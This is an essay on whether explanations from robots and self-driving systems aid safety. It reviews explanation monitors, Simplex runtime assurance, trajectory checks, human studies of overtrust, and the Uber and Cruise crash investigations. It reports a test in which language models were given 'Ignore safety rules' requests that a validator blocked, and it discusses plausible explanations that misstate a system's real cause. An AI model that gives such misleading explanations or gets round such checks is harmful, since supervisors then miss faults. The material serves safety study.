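Anyone with both the clear and the damaged image from the experiment can detect the change in the path without the text, by running the model on each image and comparing the two trajectories. A check that compares successive plans could also use the trajectories, since each covers several seconds and overlaps with the next. To be useful, the text would have to reveal something that comparing trajectories misses.

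### Repairing the text, or finding an action that fits it

Some monitors intervene before the robot moves. One is TRUST, the second network that Karnik and colleagues used to steer Alpamayo 1.5's text. After each word, it uses the camera images and the text so far to estimate how likely the finished text is to be correct. If the estimate is too low, it favours whichever of the ten most likely next words make a correct ending more probable.

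On 730 texts, its warnings agreed with a language model's verdict 88.9% of the time. It caught 86.4% of the incorrect texts and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. In one scene, it replaced a plan to steer around a nonexistent stopped vehicle with a plan to stop at a real stop sign.

Correcting the text in this way raised the share judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. It fixed about 134 incorrect texts and made 31 correct ones incorrect. When a different language model judged a random sample of the scenes, the share also rose, from 67.8% to 79.5%, but by that model's judgments TRUST had caught only 71.2% of the incorrect texts.

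TRUST could help fill the gap in Yu and colleagues' system by filtering out unreliable text. At its measured rates, it would flag about 43 of their 50 unreliable texts and 10 of the 100 reliable ones, although the two groups used different scenes and standards. It also adds about 81% to the time Alpamayo needs for each plan.

Better text improved driving in the hard scenes that Karnik and colleagues selected, but it did not make the robot arm succeed more often. Correcting the arm's text turned 68 failed attempts into successes and 77 successes into failures. A monitor that checks only whether the text is true would have recorded a clear improvement.

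In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the robot's written plan fixed and look for an action that fits it. Their robot arm writes a short plan, such as picking up the soup, and then generates ten possible sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each. A vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the arm carries out the first sequence that the model judges to match.

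This raised success by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, the arm succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 percentage points above the next best method. The approach suits this robot because its written plans were much better than its movements. When it was trained on the smallest dataset, its plans for familiar tasks were always correct, and most failures came from carrying them out badly. A third of Alpamayo's text was unreliable in Yu and colleagues' sample, so the same method could select a trajectory for Alpamayo because it followed a bad instruction.

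The method's predictions were also unusually accurate, because the robot acted in the same simulator used to predict each result. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and that model would make mistakes. The check covers only the start and end of a movement, so a movement could pass even if the robot knocked over a glass before picking up the soup.

### When an alarm can stop the robot

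All the figures from Yu and colleagues come from recorded plans, so their alarms had no effect on the driving. If each alarm had made the car brake, the best monitor would have triggered braking on 25 of the 100 plans. In 18 of those, braking would have been unnecessary and could have caused a crash.

The right sensitivity therefore depends on what an alarm triggers. If the lane-aware monitor raises an alarm only at the lowest score, 77% to 88% of its alarms are real contradictions, but it finds only 27% to 42% of all contradictions. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre. If scores up to 4 raise an alarm, the language-model monitors find at least 88% of the contradictions, but more than half of the alarms are false. That false alarm rate is acceptable only when an alarm just saves the plan for someone to review.

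A contradiction also doesn't show how much time remains. When the monitor detects one, the car might have ten seconds to stop or might already be unable to avoid a collision. Engineers have a standard design that starts from the time remaining instead and doesn't use explanations.

### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a way to upgrade a factory's control software without stopping the factory or trusting the new version. In this design, called Simplex, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the machine, a simpler, well-tested one is ready to take over, and a switching rule determines which one is in control.

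The switching rule depends on *recoverable* states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. A truck moving at full speed towards a rack one centimetre away hasn't hit anything yet, but its state isn't recoverable.

For the warehouse truck, the simple controller could just brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. The truck can then stop in time if its distance *d* from an obstacle satisfies

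*d* ≥ *v*² / (2 × 1.5)

where *v* is its speed. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 0.75 metres. Ten times a second, the software does the following:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as continuing at the same speed.
2. The decision module calculates where the truck would be after a tenth of a second of following it, and how fast it would be moving.
3. If the truck could still stop from there, it carries out the command.
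4. If not, the simple controller brakes immediately, while stopping is still possible.

Suppose the truck is 0.95 metres from a rack. If it continues at the same speed, it will be 0.80 metres away after a tenth of a second and need 0.75 metres to stop, so the decision module allows the command. One cycle later, the same command would bring it to 0.65 metres, which is too close to stop in time. The simple controller takes over, and the truck stops 5 centimetres from the rack.

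A command to speed up by 1 metre per second squared would fail earlier. From 0.95 metres, the truck would reach about 0.80 metres at 1.6 metres per second but need 0.85 metres to stop. The decision module rejects the command without knowing why the controller proposed it. Sha and colleagues deliberately base their conditions only on what can be observed from outside the controllers, so that very different programs can meet them.

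Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a rescue by a system of this kind. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning and the instructor's shouts over the radio had no effect. An automatic system then calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled its wings and pulled up. The pilot was the "complex controller" in this case, and could not explain what the aircraft was doing.

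### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does, so engineers can replace that controller without proving the safety system again. But it depends on several other things being right.

The most basic requirement is an accurate model of the robot's motion. If oil on the floor reduces the truck's braking to 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres to stop and hits the rack, although the calculation was correct for a dry floor. The distance measurement also has to be right, because the decision module can't react to a rack that the sensor misses.

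The safety software must also run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run in every cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share can remove the protection. Zhang and Ma observed an explanation layer slowing the robot's other software, which could threaten the guarantee by making the controller or decision module miss cycles.

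Working out the recoverable states is fairly easy for a truck in a straight aisle and much harder for a car among other cars. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. Software can do some of this work while the vehicle is moving. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a program that calculates every position a vehicle could reach over a short period and switches to the safety controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's possible positions.

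The backup controller doesn't always have to be simple, either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

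### Checking the trajectory itself

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to self-driving cars, though without a proof of safety. A hand-written planner and a partly learned one each propose a trajectory. A central check predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming they keep their current speed and direction, and rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision. If both trajectories pass, the car follows the one with the better score. If neither passes, it brakes hard in a straight line.

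They tested this in 1,118 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic.

| Planner | Check | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Either planner alone | Its original check | 25 |
| Both planners | None | 40 |
| Hand-written planner alone | Central check | 17 |
| Partly learned planner alone | Central check | 15 |
| Both planners | Central check | 16 |

Each planner already had a check, so the drop from 25 to 16 comes from using a stricter one. The original checks worked only below 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour) and braked about half as hard as the stricter check. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of checking at all speeds from that of braking harder. Adding a second planner improved the driving in other ways but didn't reduce collisions further.

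Le Large and colleagues attributed 10 of the 16 remaining collisions to the benchmark, for example because a scenario began too late for any planner to avoid the crash. They considered the other driver responsible for 2 more. The last 4 came from the simple prediction of other road users' movement and from errors in the detection data.

The car had to make an emergency stop in only 0.12% of time steps. This rate isn't directly comparable with the alarms raised for a quarter of Yu and colleagues' plans, because the scenes were different and some of the stops may have been unnecessary. But each planner's overall driving score, which also rewards progress and comfort, rose slightly when the central check replaced the planner's own. Frequent needless braking would probably have lowered the score.

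The central check doesn't use explanations, but its results could help produce them. Whenever it rejects a trajectory, the system records which planner proposed it and why it failed. A parallel layer could turn that record into a sentence such as "Stopped because both plans would have hit the crossing car". That would explain what actually caused the stop, but not why the planners proposed those trajectories.

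A check can be even simpler. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connects general-purpose language models to robots through a validator. For a small wheeled robot, the validator blocks any direct movement command above 1.0 metre per second or 1.5 radians per second of rotation, and any function that isn't on an approved list. The language model is instructed to explain its reasoning, but the validator checks only the command. When it blocks a command, it returns the reason so the language model can try something else.

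Cardenas and colleagues gave four language models requests such as "Ignore safety rules". Depending on the model, 9% to 43% of these requests led to at least one blocked command, and the robot never carried out a forbidden one. However, the validator's own rules define what counts as forbidden, so this result doesn't show that the permitted commands were safe. For example, a command to drive into someone at 0.9 metres per second would satisfy the speed limit. An optional laser guard can block forward motion near obstacles, but the researchers state that their rules aren't a formal safety certificate and that collision avoidance needs further layers.

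### What the words could add

For preventing collisions, a check on the trajectory has clear advantages. It works with controllers that produce no text, a false explanation can't mislead it, and engineers can calculate whether there is still time to stop. *Drive the Thoughts* found that its best monitor, which read the text, caught 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, while the two methods that ignored the text caught at most 4. One of those two looked for unusual camera images, and the other looked for road users in the area the car could reach within two seconds. Neither examined the planned trajectory, so the results don't show that reading the text works better than checking the trajectory.

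In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the text described a lane change, but the trajectory turned left into the curb. A check with an accurate map of the road's edges could reject that trajectory without using the text. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced safety monitors might catch more unsafe plans than their simple ones did, but their simulator didn't provide the physical boundaries or traffic light states that such monitors need. A fair test would run a trajectory check like Mosaic's on the same pairs of text and trajectory, then count how many more unsafe plans a check of the text catches.

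The text could help when the trajectory check has a poor description of the scene. Mosaic's check starts from a list of detected road users. A vision-language-action model may not produce such a list, in which case the check needs its own detector. If that detector misses a person and the model writes "pedestrian ahead", the text adds information the check lacks. The text helps less if the detector and the model use the same camera.

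Text is more clearly useful for detecting mistakes that don't involve collisions. A truck can drive safely to the wrong loading bay, and a robot arm can pick up the wrong can without touching anything else. Detecting these mistakes requires some record of the robot's goal, but it needn't be a sentence. If the controller also output a fixed field such as "destination: bay 3", ordinary software could compare it with the trajectory in milliseconds without interpreting free text.

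A parallel explanation layer that reads the planned trajectory before writing its explanation can pass a consistency check no matter what the plan is. It could pass Foutter and colleagues' five checks the same way. A more useful layer would use the scene, without access to the plan, to write what the truck ought to do. Comparing its output with the plan would then provide a second opinion. But that layer would in effect be another planner, and engineers would have to test it as one before letting it stop the truck.

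## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Unlike a runtime monitor, which processes explanations at a known speed and with measurable error rates, a person may ignore an explanation, believe it too readily or understand it too late. For more than a decade, researchers have tested how people react to explanations, but they have measured at least five outcomes, not all of which concern safety.

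| Outcome | Typical measure | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of clarity or satisfaction | None by itself |
| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the robot | Good or bad, depending on how reliable the robot is |
| Correct prediction | Guesses about the robot's next action | Indirect, as preparation for stepping in |
| Correct reliance | Accepting right decisions and rejecting wrong ones | Direct, if a wrong decision can hurt someone |
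| Timely intervention | Stopping or correcting the robot before harm | Direct |

The warehouse truck's supervisor might enjoy its messages, trust it and know what it will do next, but still press the stop button too late. More trust is an improvement only if the supervisor had underestimated the truck.

Many robotics studies measure only whether people like the explanations. In *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior*, Galeas and colleagues (2025) asked experts and 30 other participants to judge explanations. Participants preferred those that took account of the listener's role and exact question. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a more demanding test. A robot arm names something it is unsure how to treat, such as a nearby person or laptop, and asks for a demonstration. The researchers judge the explanation by whether the robot learns better goals from the demonstration.

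### Drivers who heard why the car was braking

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues measured people's driving as well as their opinions. They put 64 students in a simulator made from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. When it braked, one group heard no message, and the others heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead" or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

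The researchers recorded collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic light violations, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed reliably. Drivers who heard just "Car is braking" went over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who heard the full sentence, a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations.

The study by Koo and colleagues is weaker evidence for explanations than it appears. According to the abstract, "why" information improved driving, but in the results, adding "Obstacle ahead" made no difference unless the driver also heard "Car is braking". The paper doesn't report a direct comparison between hearing both messages and hearing neither, so the main finding may be that "Car is braking" on its own makes driving worse. Koo and colleagues suggest that it encourages drivers to leave the work to the car.

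The result could also be due to chance. The published test statistic corresponds to a probability of about 1.1%, slightly above the "less than 1%" stated in the paper. With six safety measures, at least one would show a difference this large about 6% of the time even if the messages had no effect.

The drivers' opinions followed a different pattern. They rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when they heard about the obstacle. According to the paper, the full sentence made them the most anxious, although they also drove most safely with it. That contrast is often cited, but its numbers are unreliable. The published averages run opposite to the paper's definition of the scale, and the stated probability of less than 0.1% should be about 2%.

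The car braked correctly each time, so nobody in this experiment had to notice an automation error. The measure that differed was the driver's own steering.

### Passengers who saw what the car had detected

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took people out on real roads and used mixed reality to add explanations to their view. The explanations showed what the car had detected, what its software was focusing on, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations.

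Showing passengers what the car had perceived, without giving reasons for its actions, improved their ratings of usability, trust, safety and awareness of the situation, and did not add to their mental load. This is consistent with the preference for reasons in Koo and colleagues' study, because the "why" message there, "Obstacle ahead", also reported what the car had detected. In both studies, people seem to have valued knowing that the car had noticed the hazard. A truck could show this by drawing a box around each person it detects, without generating any sentences.

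Kim and colleagues measured safety as how safe passengers felt. They tested displays for cars that need no help from the people inside, so there were no takeovers to measure. They also suggest using estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation. That would remove some of the clutter for passengers, but a supervisor would get the explanation when there is the least time to read it.

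Trust and awareness don't always rise together. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier displays. One that labelled the objects in view improved awareness without changing trust. Showing the car's planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan told DBusiness, a Michigan business magazine, that explanations built trust only if they came before the car acted.

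### Learning to predict a robot that opens bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured trust and prediction in the same people, which makes the two easier to compare. The robot in the study opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps. It combined a planner that had learned sequences of steps such as grasp, push and twist with a neural network that chose the next step from the forces on the gripper.

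The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Four groups also saw an explanation. Participants rated their trust that the robot could open a bottle, then watched new videos without explanations and chose the robot's next action from eight options.

| Explanation shown during the first videos | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
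|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary at the end | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Live display of gripper forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Live display of planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The live display of planned steps raised correct predictions by 16 percentage points. This is good evidence that an accurate view of a robot's planning teaches people something they can still use once the display is gone. A warehouse could show such a display during training, when nobody has to read it in time to prevent a collision.

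The text summary seems to have improved predictions by 11 points without raising trust. The difference in predictions is less certain, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups compared. The result still shows why a trust rating can't be used to measure understanding.

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that earn the most trust are not necessarily the parts that make it work best. This claim is about the two components of their system, the planner and the force network. Across all five bottles, each component alone succeeded about equally often. Force sensing helped most with the hardest cap, but displaying the forces did little to increase trust. The combined system had both the highest trust rating and the best performance, so the study did not find that the most trusted explanations came from an inferior method, as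 people sometimes report.

It is unclear what the higher trust ratings mean for safety. Every group had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, yet those who saw both displays rated it 11 points higher. The researchers didn't compare these ratings with how often the robot actually succeeded, so the displays could have corrected excessive doubt or made people overconfident. The predictions also covered ordinary steps, not whether the robot was about to fail.

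### Reasons written to sound human

The bottle robot's displays came from the software that controlled it. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) deliberately produced explanations separately from the controlling software. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They then used these recordings to train a neural network to write a human-sounding reason for each move by a software player. They call each reason a rationale, and state that it need not reveal how the player made its decision.

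The software player learned a score for each possible move in each situation and chose the highest-scoring move. The rationale generator received the game board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives, but not those scores, so it is a shallow parallel explanation layer.

The researchers built two versions of the explanation generator. One used only the small area around the frog, which was all the software player needed, and the other used the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first produced the explanation that there were cars to the left and in front, while the second produced the explanation that the frog would be more central and have more time to react. Both explanations sound reasonable, but the experiment didn't test whether either was the basis for the player's move.

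Participants rated the rationales on criteria such as whether they seemed human-like and inspired confidence. In a second study, participants preferred the detailed rationales from the whole-board version when the context allowed. That version could mention objects outside the area the software player used to make its decisions, so people who prefer detail can favour reasons that could not have influenced the decision.

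Ehsan and colleagues say that more technical explanations may have to supplement their rationales. In *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Riedl, a co-author, recalls watching the Go program AlphaGo play. The commentators were wrong about how the program worked, but Riedl found their account of its thinking essential for following the game. That is a fair defence of commentary for an audience, but the truck's supervisor also has to decide whether to stop the machine, and a plausible explanation that gives the wrong cause can lead to the wrong decision.

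### Wrong explanations and meaningless ones

People sometimes notice a bad explanation. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated videos of a self-driving car. Each participant saw nine drives three times: once with a correct explanation, once with an explanation that was right about the action but wrong about the reason, and once with an explanation that was wrong about both. The driving was the same each time and always lawful and accurate.

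Wrong explanations lowered participants' comfort in relying on the car, increased their wish to take control and even reduced their rating of its driving. The effects were stronger for more serious errors. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study, reports that comfort was low to moderate even when every explanation was correct.

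Whether this loss of confidence is sensible depends on the car's design. In a reasoning-first controller, whose text affects its actions, a false reason may be an early sign of bad driving. In a car with a parallel layer, the same false reason might show only that the layer explains the driving poorly. In that case, a passenger who grabbed the wheel because of it would be interrupting a car that was driving well.

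The errors were unusually easy to spot because participants could see the road and had watched the same drive with other explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts mostly failed to notice wrong explanations. A supervisor would have the same trouble noticing that "Stopped for a person" is wrong when there is a person in the aisle but pallet wrap caused the stop. The experiment also didn't test the more dangerous combination of a convincing explanation and bad driving.

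Explanations can mislead even AI experts. MIT Technology Review describes a Microsoft study in which 11 of the company's AI professionals examined a model with two popular explanation tools. The tools sometimes helped them find missing data. But the professionals often misread the charts and became too confident about deploying the model, even when the researchers had altered the output so that it made no sense. A survey of about 200 other specialists found similar misplaced confidence.

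That study used census data, not a robot, and its main group was small. Harmanpreet Kaur, who worked on it, was surprised that people invented stories to account for oddities in the data. An engineer who does this with a false robot log could explain away the detail that would have exposed the fault.

### Following a robot through smoke

People can rely on a robot too much even when it explains nothing. The best-known demonstration is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a 2016 study by Robinette, Li and colleagues. Each of the 26 participants first met a robot during an ordinary task. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot's directions.

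All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. Thirteen is a small group, but it is very unlikely that all 13 would follow the robot if fewer than three-quarters of people would follow one they had just seen fail. The study measured behaviour, which makes it more relevant to safety than a trust questionnaire.

The emergency seems to have been essential. Computerworld (2016) reports that in other experiments without one, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A newer study, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect when 50 people talked and made joint decisions with a humanoid robot. The robot's mistakes reduced both trust and its influence on people's decisions, whether or not it used gestures and eye contact.

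People may not distrust a robot for long after it makes a mistake. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects, then chose whether to bet two dollars on its next attempt or on a coin toss. When the robot succeeded immediately after a failure, they were as willing to bet on it as when it had not failed at all, whatever the type of failure.

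Betting real money is a better measure of confidence than a rating, but we can learn little about safety from this bet because anyone who thinks the robot succeeds more than half the time should bet on it. Someone who expects it to fail once in ten attempts should therefore bet the same way as someone who expects it to fail once in ten thousand.

These studies didn't test explanations, but they suggest how much a supervisor may already rely on a robot before reading its explanation, especially in an emergency or after a run of successes. A fluent message such as "Path clear" could increase that reliance.

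### A response time of 4.7 seconds

*CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) reports one of the few results directly about intervention. CT-SAFR checks a language model's reasoning in a simulated warehouse robot. Its first three layers check the logic of the text, physical limits, and whether repeated attempts lead to the same action. The fourth shows the operator a summary of the reasoning, alerts and confidence levels.

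Across 50 "intervention scenarios", the operators' average response time fell from 12.3 to 4.7 seconds, and the share of correct decisions rose from 78% to 94%, or from 39 to 47 in 50 cases. An improvement this large would be impressive if it were reliable.

The paper doesn't report who the operators were, how many took part or what training they had. It also doesn't describe the display they used before, or specify when timing began and what counted as a response. The statistical test compares the same scenarios under both conditions. If the same people saw each scenario twice and used the new display second, they could have been faster because they already knew the answer. Because the new display combines alerts with explanations, a simple alarm might have produced the whole gain.

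The paper's other figures for the display are inconsistent. The paper attributes 15% of the unsafe outputs caught to human review through the display. With all four layers, 2.4% of outputs remained unsafe, compared with 18.3% without any checks. If the display accounted for 15% of that reduction, removing it should have doubled the unsafe share to about 4.8%, but in the paper's own test the share stayed at 2.4%. According to a note in the paper, the display affects how fast people intervene, not what the system detects, which also contradicts the 15%.

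The 4.7-second figure is therefore very weak evidence that explanations speed up supervisors. It also might not carry over to a real shift, because someone who works through 50 interventions in an experiment is expecting the next one. In the simulation, people had to intervene only 31 times in 1,000 hours, or about once every 32 hours.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) has a more realistic set-up. People supervise a four-legged Spot robot on a map, decide whether its alerts require action and guide it with waypoints. At the same time, they check the labels it has given to objects in photographs. Adding explanations to half of the alerts in this set-up could show whether explanations help busy supervisors or distract them.

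Supervisors may also look mainly at the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), most participants watched the robot's behaviour to decide when to step in, and novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. That works when a robot is stuck in a corner, but a truck on course to hit someone shows neither sign. An early warning could help novices most in that case, if they have time to act on it.

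### Time to read and time to stop

Suppose a supervisor reads four words a second, an ordinary reading speed, and needs one more second to decide and press the button. The warehouse truck moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, while a car moves at 50 kilometres per hour and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The table shows how far each travels from when the message appears until it stops. The last two rows use CT-SAFR's response times as reported.

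| What the supervisor does | Time until the button press | Truck stops after | Car stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts without reading | 1.0 s | 2.3 m | 28 m |
| Reads "Obstacle ahead" | 1.5 s | 3.0 m | 35 m |
| Reads "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 2.8 s | 4.9 m | 52 m |
| Reads a 22-word *Frogger* rationale | 6.5 s | 10.5 m | 104 m |
| Responds with CT-SAFR's display | 4.7 s | 7.8 m | 79 m |
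| Responds without CT-SAFR's display | 12.3 s | 19.2 m | 185 m |

If a person steps out four metres ahead of the truck, the supervisor has about 2.2 seconds to press the button before it is too late. That is enough time for the two-word message but not the seven-word one. At CT-SAFR's improved response time, the truck could stop before reaching the person only if it were travelling at 0.8 metres per second or less. A slower truck would be safer with or without a display.

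These figures assume that the message appears immediately and that the supervisor is already looking at the screen. Even HEXAR, the fastest of the layers with published timings, would deliver the two-word message too late. A spoken message would let the supervisor look elsewhere but would not save time. At a normal speaking rate of about 2.5 words a second, the longest message in Koo and colleagues' simulator takes almost three seconds to hear, so if it began a second before the car braked, it ended nearly two seconds afterwards.

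A warning has to reach the supervisor while the truck can still stop, but false reassurance such as "Aisle clear" can cause harm even if it comes ten seconds before anyone steps out, if it leads the supervisor to look away. In a fast emergency, a parallel layer's errors may therefore affect what the supervisor does more than its correct warnings do.

### When explanations helped and when they did harm

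Some of the best recent evidence on correct reliance comes from outside robotics. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent with help from a model that classified eight of every ten correctly. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw which concepts it had detected, such as time pressure or a request to reply.

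When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its verdict. The overall figures imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from general distrust of it. But since the model was usually right, total accuracy rose only from 81% to 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both experiments, the concepts helped when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts themselves and changed them to see what happened.

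Readers can use an explanation to catch a mistake if they can check it against the world. Participants could look for time pressure in the email, and the safety driver in the CW-Net trial could see the cyclist despite the planner's low score. A supervisor can't check a claim about the planner's internal reasoning by looking. Changing concepts to see what happens is possible during training or a fault review, but not while a truck is moving.

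Other experiments since 2025 also confirm some earlier findings, that wrong explanations and visible mistakes lower people's opinion of a machine and that reliance can return quickly after a success. They don't settle whether explanations lead to timely takeovers. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) came closer than most by asking 39 people in an immersive simulator how willing they were to take control when the car's perception made errors, but willingness is weak evidence of whether someone would take over in time.

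Explanations did harm, or created the conditions for it, when they led people to trust the machine more than they should have. The professionals in Microsoft's study trusted charts that made no sense, and the message "Car is braking" may have led drivers to pay less attention to their own steering. Making models more transparent does not reliably solve this problem. An earlier Microsoft study, described by MIT Technology Review, found that transparent models can make it harder for non-experts to notice and correct a model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

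This favours having the warehouse truck give short alerts about what it detects while moving, and detailed explanations before or after the shift, when people can test them against recorded data.

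## Accident investigations, safety standards and law

Accident investigators check accounts of what a machine did against recorded data. Two self-driving car crashes, in 2018 and 2023, left enough data to estimate what explanations people would have received from a parallel explanation layer at the time.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles (71 kilometres) an hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the software's record of how it classified Herzberg and its predictions of her path. The car had no explanation layer, so the commentary in the last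 column is invented.

| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded | What a faithful commentary would say |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | "Vehicle ahead, not in my path" |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | "Stationary object, not in my path" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | "Vehicle in the next lane" |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | "Cyclist in the next lane" |
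| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | "Steering right around an object" |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, braking suppressed | "Cyclist in my path" |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, alert sounds | "Slowing down" |

The commentary would have matched what the software computed, and it would have been reassuring until the last second and a half. When "Cyclist in my path" appeared, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. A layer that captioned the front camera would have done little better, because Herzberg became visible in the recording only about two seconds before impact. (People at the scene could see considerably further than the video suggests.)

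The software failed to predict the pedestrian's path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Without them, it treated her as standing still or moving along the lane like traffic. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Investigators needed the full sequence of classifications and a description of the tracking rule to find this fault. A language model asked for a short, readable summary might well have reported only "vehicle in the next lane" and left out the changes in classification, which were the best clue.

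Other causes lay outside the perception data. Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake violently, and the operator got no alert during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. A camera facing the operator recorded her looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car to one.

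A spoken "Object ahead" might have made the operator look up in time, but so might the Volvo's own collision warning, which needed no language model and which the car switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver didn't respond, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the others. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

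The recorded data were more useful for fixing the software. Uber changed it to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes, and to brake fully even when that can only make a collision less severe. Uber estimated that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It ran over her and stopped, then pulled over towards the curb with her trapped underneath.

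Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision and moved the car instead of making an emergency stop. Most of the woman's body was outside the laser sensor's view. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked her. It also got the car's location wrong and did not recognise that the car was already in the lane beside the curb.

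A faithful commentary would have been something like "Side collision detected, pulling over for safety". That message is more dangerous than the commentary in Tempe because it gives a good reason for the wrong action, so a remote supervisor would have had little cause to object.

An explanation layer with its own image-recognition model might have detected the woman's legs in the side camera's images and produced an output that contradicted the software's. But nobody was in the car to read it. The car dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) at 7.7 miles an hour, which takes roughly two seconds, so only an automatic check that could stop the car could have helped her.

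People at Cruise then gave accounts that were accurate but incomplete. According to Fortune (2024), the company initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before meetings with officials the next day, but that Cruise let the video "speak for itself". Cruise later acknowledged that this omission was part of the reason California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. A language model could also produce a summary like "The car stopped after hitting her" from a complete log, so investigators need the log as well as the summary.

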